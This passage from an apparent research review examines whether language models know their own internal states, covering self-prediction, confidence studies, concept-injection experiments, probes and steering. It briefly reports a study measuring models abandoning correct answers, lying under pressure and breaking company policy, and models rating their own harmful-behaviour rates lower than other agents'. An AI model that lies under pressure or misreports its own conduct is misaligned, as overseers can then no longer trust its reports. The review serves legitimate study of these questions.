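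They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were almost identical, such as copies of one model that started training from different random numbers. In the first experiment, each model compared pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured its preference directly from the probabilities that it gave to the two sentences:

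direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model introspects when it replies, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

The correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences was never above 0.25, even though the models did well on the grammar itself. Replies matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But after the researchers accounted for similarity, models had no extra advantage in matching their own preferences, and did slightly worse than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result for Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense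 and random strings of words.

Larger models' replies agreed better with the direct preferences of larger models in general, not just their own. Someone who compared each model only with itself could easily have mistaken this for introspection improving with size. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the largest models, they still found no advantage for a model predicting itself.

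One weakness of the experiment is that its prompts asked about English, not about the model. A model that knows a grammar rule can apply it without using the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and we wouldn't call that a failure of self-knowledge. The experiment shows that such replies don't draw on privileged access, but a model might still have such access and use it to answer a different question. Song and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their models, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly too without fine-tuning.

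*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reading that fits both sets of results. According to the paper, a model predicts itself better than other models can predict it because it has access to the abstractions it has learned. The paper doesn't take this as evidence that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. On this reading, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether being the same model counts as a kind of access.

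### Guessing the temperature

Sampling temperature looks like a good test of introspection because it can vary between conversations, so a model can't have memorised it. Comșa and Shanahan count a model's correct judgement of its temperature as introspection, even though the model can only infer the setting from its own text. They compare this to theories that people understand their own minds as they understand other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

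Their evidence was a few conversations, meant to clarify the concept rather than measure how well models do. Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature when asked directly to estimate it. When told in the prompt that it had one, the model correctly reported a low temperature in one example but failed to report a high one in another.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of someone who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can say whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading.

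They then repeated the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and to judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so they seem to have judged the style of the text.

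For the second study, the researchers kept sentences from the low and high ends of the temperature range and asked all four models to judge them. Models did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences. But no model beat chance, so the comparison can't show how well one model can judge another when the task is possible. The result still counts against privileged access, which should have raised a model's accuracy on its own sentences above chance.

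But privileged access was unlikely here from the start, because temperature only affects how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report states that their activations do contain.

### One shared scale of difficulty

In a preprint from the company Pareto AI, Moran and Whiting looked for individual self-knowledge in the confidence of 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered factual recall, professional knowledge, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer it.

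They first used factor analysis, which finds a small number of hidden dimensions that account for the correlations among many measurements, to ask how many separate scales of difficulty the models were using. Ordinary correlations are misleading for yes-or-no answers. If two models rank questions in the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 90% and the other only to the easiest 30%, the correlation between their answers is 0.22. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a graded sense of difficulty and switches from yes to no at some threshold, and estimates how well the graded senses agree. In this example, the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

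On the factual recall benchmark, a single dimension accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed mostly in how readily they said yes. The professional knowledge and law benchmarks also had a dominant but weaker dimension. The mathematics and programming benchmarks had no clear shared scale, but their data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

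The shared scale was not very accurate. On factual recall, questions' positions on it had a correlation of 0.59 with their positions on the main dimension of actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions where nearly all the models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same yes-or-no answer. Part of this drop is expected, because removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation. Even so, the models' shared sense of difficulty seems most useful for questions that are very easy or nearly impossible.

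The more direct test compares two models at a time to see whether the more confident one is more likely to be right. For each question, the researchers subtracted one model's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the other's, and did the same with their results. They then calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the two sets of differences. A τ of 0 means that differences in confidence don't help predict which model will do better.

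The average τ was tiny but statistically significant, at 0.037 on factual recall and 0.025 on the harder mathematics benchmark. General ability explains these values. If a strong model and a weak one rank questions by difficulty in the same way, and each has a roughly accurate estimate of its overall ability, both will predict success on the easy questions and failure on the hardest. On the questions in between, the strong model will predict success, the weak one will predict failure, and the strong one will answer correctly more often. This makes τ positive, although neither model has any self-knowledge about individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

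The exception was the MATH dataset, the other mathematics benchmark, where τ averaged 0.072 and the signal persisted between equally accurate models. But the signal came from pairs in which only one model had training in reasoning. Pairs of two reasoning models, or of two models without that training, had no significant signal. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting's definition of individuated metacognition excludes answers reached this way.

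Moran and Whiting picked one or two models per benchmark, asked each the confidence question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. In six of seven cases, the average confidence of all the models predicted the chosen model's success better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual recall, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group's average and 0.62 for the model's own confidence. This comparison is weaker than it looks because averages are less noisy than individual judgements. The group's average can predict better even if the model has private information. A better test would check whether adding the model's own confidence to the group's average improves the prediction.

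### What yes-or-no answers may miss

Moran and Whiting used yes-or-no answers because many developers don't release token probabilities and models from different developers use percentage scales differently. As a result, they couldn't distinguish a model that was 95% sure from one that was 60% sure, since both would say yes.

When Kadavath and colleagues tested two similar models, the models' graded scores differed by only five to seven percentage points on questions that one model knew and the other didn't. Shifts that small would seldom turn a yes into a no. Moran and Whiting's result therefore rules out large differences in self-knowledge that models express in words, but not small differences or ones that appear only in the activations.

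Self-knowledge can also be hard to detect when two models tend to get the same questions right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did, which suggests that being a good general predictor helps more than being the model whose answers are predicted. But if the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, Qwen could predict Llama's success by predicting its own.

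Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, separated these possibilities. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the question alone whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes read the target's own activations, and others read those of another model given the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

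Across all questions, reading the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, the advantage was about 5% and appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. There was no advantage in mathematics. One explanation is that retrieving a fact leaves a trace specific to the model before the model answers, while success on a math problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

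The 5% probably overstates the advantage. The outside probe was trained on all the questions, and on most of them, signs that the outside model will succeed also predict that the target will. On the disagreements, those signs lead the probe to the wrong prediction. This can only happen if a model's activations carry signs of its own success, so the result still supports some private information. The outside probe has the same disadvantage in mathematics but performs about as well as the target's own probe, which makes the lack of an advantage there more convincing.

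These probes are external to the model, so they show what information its activations contain but not whether the model can use it. A check with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same overall pattern. The larger model was also a better outside observer, which made the self-advantage harder to detect.

### Predicting behaviour without special training

Naphade and colleagues argue that current models have privileged access even without fine-tuning. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its reply, predicts which option it would choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, identifies which of five similar questions led to a given reply, or writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. On average, models did better with their own outputs than other models did with those outputs (p = 0.021).

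The other models are a weak control because they had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, and the comparison doesn't account for similarity between models. In the clue game, for example, two copies of a model may succeed because they make the same word associations.

The result on ethical dilemmas has another possible explanation. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its prediction was closer to the choice it actually made than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention across more of the text. They suggest that this produces a more careful analysis of the dilemma, which could improve the prediction even if the model doesn't know more about itself.

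The scores show no clear trend with size. The largest model with a published size, Hermes 4 405B, came last of ten with an average of 55.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B came second with 66.7%. Across three successive Gemini Flash models, the average rose only from 61.5% to 62.6%. These rankings may be unreliable, because the text describes Qwen3-235B as considerably worse at self-prediction than every other model, but the results table puts it fourth.

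Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used stricter controls and more recent models. They measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, lied under pressure or broke a company's policy, among other behaviors. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The study covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and tested those three with and without reasoning.

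When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. A model's predictions about itself fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

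Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this result. On the tests of breaking company policy, nearly all of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model, although those tests involve long interactions that are hard to predict from their opening. The most capable models predicted AI behaviour in general better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

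Explanations may carry more private information than predictions do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict its behaviour, then replaced the explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family, even when the replacements came from stronger models. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they had written out earlier, but the Gemma 3 models don't reason in this way, and their own explanations also helped more. The objection about similarity still applies, because the replacements never came from the same family and an explanation from a very similar model might have helped just as much.

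### Observers that aren't models

The observer can be much simpler than a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produced in a model. They then showed the model some labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Above-chance accuracy looked like introspection because the labels came from the model's internal states.

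But the activations partly reflect what the sentences are about, so the labels might be predictable from the sentences themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tests this with a simple classifier that receives only the numbers a model assigns to each word before processing it in context. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B. When the labels depended on the activations but not on the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Results for a 70-billion-parameter model were similar, so the larger model also showed no sign of special access to its own activations.

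Using labels that come from activations therefore doesn't guarantee that a test measures self-knowledge. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher changes the activations directly, so the text alone can't reveal the change.

### A rise with capability but no observer

Suppose two new models replace the pair in the earlier example. Each states 90% confidence on the easy-looking questions and gets 90 right, and states 10% confidence on the hard-looking ones and gets 10 right. Overall accuracy is still 50%, but AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If the questions that only one model gets right are again split evenly, AUROC on those is still 0.5. The models' difficulty estimates now predict their results better, but neither model has gained any information about itself that the other lacks.

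Most of the evidence that self-knowledge rises with capability can't rule this out, because tests such as AA-Omniscience and Ackerman's Second Chance Game don't compare the model with an outside observer.

The distinction may not matter to a user deciding which answers to check, but it matters a great deal to a company that sends each question to whichever of several models is most confident. If the models share one scale of difficulty, the most confident one may just have a greater tendency to report high confidence.

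The few studies that include both an observer and models of different sizes don't show a clear rise in private self-knowledge as models get larger. This doesn't prove that private self-knowledge has stopped growing, because observers improve too. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare models with observers that are equally capable, similar in design and trained on the same records, and repeat the comparison at several sizes.

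## Whether models detect changes to their own internal states, and whether size matters

Concept injection changes a model's activations but not the text it reads, so a model that detects the change has information that an outside observer lacks.

### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using nine Claude models. To find a model's activation pattern for bread, he gave it the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", which removes what all such prompts have in common:

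v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Next he opened a new conversation that had nothing to do with bread. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. From just before the question to the end of the reply, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations h at the same layer:

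h′ = h + α × v

Detection requires a suitable injection strength α. Models usually detect nothing at low strengths, and at high strengths they may write nonsense or respond as if they were something other than a language model. After a strong injection of "vegetables", one model replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

A second model graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and do so in that order, with the report coming before any mention of the concept. Otherwise, a model could see "bread" in its own reply and infer that the concept had been injected. Trials without an injection gave the false-alarm rate.

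### Results on Claude models

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at their best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When models failed, they usually denied an injection, sometimes while showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

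Lindsey calls a report introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate and caused by the state it describes, as Comșa and Shanahan also require. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, so it isn't enough for the state to make certain words more likely. Suppose a researcher activates the concept of love in a model and asks what it is thinking about. The model may write "I am thinking about love" only because the activation made the word "love" more likely. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, because activating the concept of love doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely. Lindsey says his evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect.

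The two models that performed best were also the most capable, but performance among the other seven did not closely follow capability, so the apparent trend depends on two closely related models. The samples were small too. On a variant of the prompt, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 31%. Lindsey also notes that the Claude models differ in many ways besides capability.

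Post-training mattered. Base models raised many false alarms, and none of them did better with an injection than without one. Some of Anthropic's unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals also raised false alarms, but others did better than the released versions, which were reluctant to do the task.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of that word into the activations before the word appeared, they more often accepted it as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. Opus 4.1 responded most strongly to injections slightly past the middle of the network, earlier than in the first experiment, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

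### Large open models

An independent researcher reported in an informal post that Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials under Lindsey's criteria, and no false alarms in 80. The researcher tested two concepts, love and text in capital letters, on a compressed copy of the model, and concluded that the ability probably depends on something in Anthropic's post-training.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a different result for the same model using 821 concepts. Up to 31.7% of Llama's coherent replies reported an injected thought, and up to 12.9% named the right concept. For Qwen3-235B, the highest rates were 53.9% and 13.9%. Neither model gave any false positives, but there were only 50 trials without an injection for Llama and 30 for Qwen.

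The choice of layers probably explains much of the disagreement. Llama did best with injections at layer 30. At layer 70 its detection rate was 4.3%, and at layer 80 it named the right concept 0.7% of the time. The informal post covered layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, because Claude had done best about two thirds of the way through its layers. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and Lindsey's stricter criteria make success even rarer. The failed replication is therefore only weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability.

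### Noticing an injection or only being disturbed by it

An injection disturbs all of the model's later processing, so a model that would normally answer "no" might answer "yes" just because its usual answer has become less likely. *Introspection or entropy?*, an informal post, makes this objection to experiments on open models and compares such a model to someone who learns that they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror.

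To test whether injecting a concept just makes a model more likely to say "yes", researchers can inject the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no rise in "yes" answers. Small open models can fail this test. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect at all 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, although the paper allows that larger models may differ. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), two open models detected changes no better than chance (AUROC 0.5), even after researchers calibrated the injection strength.

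Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that were closer to the real one. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen reported injections into the other model as often as into itself, so its reports at those layers are not evidence that it detected its own. At layer 30, it answered "yes" about the hands in 29% of trials and about the cow in 16%, but it answered "yes" more often when asked about an injection into itself. Some detection remains after these controls, but much less than the raw rates suggest.

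Qwen and Llama also seem to detect only that something is unusual, not what it is. 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". That was Llama's most common wrong guess too, and "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false alarms from one of Anthropic's unreleased Opus 4 variants. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones.

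The model's naming of the concept therefore seems to come mostly from the injection, which keeps pushing the model towards related words. Whether the model says "yes" at all is better evidence of self-knowledge in Lindsey's test.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a model ten labelled words and inject a concept at one of them, or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and only the first token of its reply counts. Because this isn't a yes-or-no question, a general push towards "yes" can't help the model answer correctly.

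| Model | Right label after injection | Right "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. The models scored below that with random patterns of the same strength, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result. They also scored low when the concept word replaced another word and nothing was injected. The task favors the models, because it uses only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Still, a model with 4 billion parameters can detect some injections, so this doesn't require a very large model. The table includes only one model per family, so it can't show a trend with size.

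Even if models do detect injected states, this may be weak evidence of ordinary self-knowledge, because injections don't occur in normal use. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that models are detecting anomalies in general, because they can't reliably tell an injection from a matching oddity in the text. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly is introspection if the anomaly is internal and the model's report depends on it. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means, but a model that can't tell whether an anomaly is internal or in the text has a limited kind of self-knowledge.

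Some models can, to a degree, tell an injected concept apart from the text they are reading. Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All nine Claude models scored well above chance on the two tasks combined, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest.

Images can make it harder for a model to detect changes to its internal states. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a model that reads both images and text. With a plain grey image, it correctly reported an injected thought in 34.7% of trials, but a real photograph suppressed these reports. The researchers then replaced the photograph's activations with those of the grey image, starting partway through the network. This restored the reports when the replacement started at layer 15, but not when it started at layer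 25 or later. In the later-layer trials, the model claimed to see the injected concept in the image 69% to 77% of the time.

### Size sweeps on Qwen models

The largest comparison of sizes, also an informal post, covers six Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using four concepts and 24,600 trials. Its score is the pass rate with an injection minus the failure rate without one. The score rises from −35 points at 0.5 billion parameters to +28 at 3 billion and +41 at 14 billion, then falls to −49 at 32 billion.

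The fall is misleading because the largest model refused to discuss its experiences in 44% of trials, and the author counted every refusal as a failure, whether or not there was an injection. Without the refusals, its score is +20. A version of the same size with further training on computer code never refused and scored almost +59. The author concludes that introspection grows with size and that post-training can hide it.

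However, the question was whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing. The post treats a description of quiet and emptiness after an injection of "silence" as a sign of introspection, but the injection could produce that description without the model detecting anything. Silence was also by far the easiest concept, averaging 66 points over the three middle sizes, against 17 for "ocean". Some of the rise with size may therefore come from larger models writing more coherently about an injected concept.

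*Same size, different mind*, another informal post, found no such rise. None of the Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters ever named the injected concept. The largest reported an injected thought in 47% of trials with an injection and in none without one, so it may have detected something it couldn't name. The code-trained version named the concept 2.3% of the time. Both posts found a large difference between two models of the same size. This is better evidence for an effect of post-training than of scale.

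### Signals that fade before the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked inside the code-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for signs that it detected injected concepts. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could still draw on the stored results of its earlier processing, but the injection no longer affected it directly.

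At first, the model barely seemed to detect the injected concepts. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then applied the logit lens, a method that converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. Although they had injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42, the detection signal first appeared around layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% with an injection in some conditions. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers of the 64-layer network.

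The signal also carried some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best prompt, it carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, though the model never identified "cats" or "bread". This doesn't prove that the model recognised the injection because, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, traces of a concept can persist in a model without the model registering them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

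If a model has internal signals that it doesn't report, we can misread how introspection changes with size. Suppose a small model has an internal sign of an injection in 30% of trials and reports it every time. A larger model has one in 60% of trials, but its developer trained it to deny having thoughts, so it reports only a sixth of them and its detection rate is 10%. From these scores, we would conclude that introspection had got worse with size, although the internal signal had become twice as common. The opposite mistake is just as easy, since a developer who relaxes those denials in the next model will raise its score without giving it any new access to its internal states.

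The prompt can have a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave three models a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, so 50% is chance.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

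Llama is the best of the three models without the document and the worst with it. The larger Qwen model does better than the smaller one in both conditions, but their post-training also differed. When the smaller Qwen model was asked a different question, whether some concept seemed especially salient, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. Comparing model sizes with a single prompt may therefore partly measure how well that prompt suits each model.

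### What post-training changes inside the model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-3.1-32B through its training and found evidence both that models detect injections because of post-training and that they do so in spite of it. The base model claimed injections whether or not there were any, and it still did after the next stage, which trained it to imitate example answers. Detection first rose above the false-alarm rate after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies.

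The researchers then ran their own versions of this stage, starting from the model that had only imitated examples. After training on 5,000 pairs of replies, the model's detection rate was 14 points above its false-alarm rate. After training on only the better replies, it was 13.5 points below, so the gain seems to come from comparing replies. Pairs from any of the subjects the researchers tried worked, and none of the subjects was essential.

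Their work on Gemma3-27B suggests why. Certain features inside the model, which the researchers call gates, promote "no" as the default answer. An injection sets off many weaker signals that suppress the gates. When the researchers held the gates at their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to guess fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming largely use different mechanisms. In the base model, the leading gate responded much more weakly to injections.

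Post-training therefore seems to make the model reliably answer "no" by default, though an injection can change that answer. It also makes the model too ready to say "no", so most of its ability to detect injections did not show up in its ordinary answers. When the researchers removed the activation pattern that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

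Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their three smaller models. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads affects whether a model reports an injection at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models usually named the word from the later heads' outputs.

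This is some of the best evidence that one kind of self-knowledge relies on identifiable components, though those components may not be specific to it. Many of the gates in Gemma are also active when the model gives ordinary negative answers, so detection seems to use part of the general process for answering questions. Neither study tested whether disabling these components would leave the models' reasoning intact.

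### Self-related states that the prompt creates

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for self-related information in models' activations instead of asking models to report it. They wrote pairs of prompts that asked the same question but framed it differently. For example, one prompt told the model that it was a mathematical expert, and the other told it that it was a small model that often made mistakes. They then trained probes to predict from the activations which framing the prompt used. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

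| What the framing changes | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 235B | Llama-4-Scout 109B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be scored | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The model's ability | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The cost of errors | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effort | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Audience | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
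| Precise or open-ended answer | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Four of the six dimensions were partly separable at 0.6 billion parameters. The other two were near chance at that size, but clearly separable at 14 billion and almost perfectly separable at 30 billion. Llama-4-Scout does not fit this pattern despite its size, but its figures look odd. All six are multiples of one-seventh rounded to two decimal places, which is what testing its probes on only seven examples would produce, yet the paper reports 400 examples for each dimension.

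A bigger problem is that the prompts state what the probes detect. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a probe could identify the effort framing perfectly after the first layer, where it may have picked up only the wording. The probes also worked on a new set of factual questions, with a mean accuracy of 81%, so they probably didn't rely on the subject of the questions, but they could still have relied on cues from the framing. The rise with size therefore shows that larger models encode the framing more distinctly, but it doesn't show that they know more about themselves.

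In the steering experiments, adding the "expert" pattern to the 14-billion-parameter model's activations raised its accuracy on mathematical word problems from 25% to 44%. A model's representation of its own ability can therefore affect its reasoning, even when that representation comes from a flattering prompt rather than self-knowledge. Adding or subtracting the audience pattern had almost no effect, although the larger models encoded it clearly.

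### Trying to control an internal state

To test whether models can also control their internal states, Lindsey told them to think about a word such as "aquariums" while copying out an unrelated sentence. In all nine models, the activations resembled the pattern for that word more closely than when he told them not to think about it. The less capable models typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions, so the models ranked differently on this ability than on detection. But the word appears in the prompt, and reading it could account for some of the effect.

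*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, based on experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity from a score alone. A model repeats one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition it receives a score from 0 to 100 and tries to raise it, without knowing what the score measures. The score comes from a probe that measures a quality such as positive sentiment in the model's activations. Someone who sees only the sentence and the scores can't tell what the model is supposed to change, so the target meets a strict definition of privileged access. In earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues, the models could write new sentences, so they could succeed just by writing something that sounded kind.

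Half of the test compares results under opposite rewards. If a model can control the state, its activations should become more positive when positive ones earn points and more negative when negative ones do. Aoki and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On the sentiment task, the activation readings drifted upwards under both rewards and when the scores were random. Some differences between the rewards were statistically significant, but they were small and did not recur across models and datasets.

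The task may be too hard to reveal a modest ability. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the scores were noisy. The models also always output their most likely next token and had to repeat the same sentence, so they had little opportunity to try something different and learn from the result. A person doing the human version can try different thoughts between scores.

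## What training, reasoning and compression do to self-knowledge

Injecting a concept changes a model only while the injection lasts, whereas training changes its parameters. Developers also change models in ways that take less compute than training, such as letting them reason before answering or compressing them. Researchers can use each of these changes to test whether self-knowledge can change without a change in performance, or the reverse.

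### What a dissociation can prove

A dissociation is a result in which an intervention changes one ability but not another. Neuropsychologists have long used such results to argue that two abilities are separate. Suppose a patient with a brain injury can recognise words from a list but can't recall them. The injury may have destroyed one of two memory systems, but recall is also harder than recognition, so a general weakening of memory could produce the same result. The case for two systems is much stronger if another patient shows the reverse pattern.

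A one-way dissociation in a language model is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose training raises accuracy on 300 questions from 60% to 70% and AUROC stays at 0.70. With so few questions, the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.06, so self-knowledge may have improved by too little to detect. Both scores could also depend on general capability alone, if AUROC is less sensitive to it in that range.

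This last explanation is ruled out if, starting from the same model, one change raises only accuracy and another raises only AUROC. If both scores depended only on general capability and never fell as it grew, both changes would have raised capability, and the one that raised it more should have raised both scores. A single change that raises one score and lowers the other also rules the explanation out.

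AUROC can fall just because a more accurate model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A rise in AUROC at constant accuracy is therefore more convincing evidence of a change in self-knowledge than a fall in AUROC as accuracy improves.

### Reasoning before answering

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked out an answer, considered how confident it was, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six datasets, the reasoning model had the better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

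The two factual datasets are the most informative because reasoning does little for accuracy on them. On trivia questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 82% right and its ordinary counterpart got 81%, but GLM-Z1's AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.675 for the counterpart. On the other factual dataset, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart but still had the higher AUROC.

The study probably has fewer than 36 real comparisons. The results for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, which would hardly ever happen with two different models. If one set of figures is a copying error, the study covers only five reasoning models. The error could also affect one of the study's main arguments. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters, and Yoon and colleagues attribute its better confidence when it reasons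 to the reasoning itself.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They put three examples of exploratory reasoning into the prompts of ordinary chat models, without any training. On the trivia questions, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.714 | 0.784 |
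| GLM-4-32B | 78.3% | 80.0% | 0.631 | 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 72.8% | 70.8% | 0.712 | 0.798 |

Qwen's accuracy did not change, and EXAONE's fell slightly. This is good evidence that a model's stated confidence can become more informative even when the model does not get better at the task.

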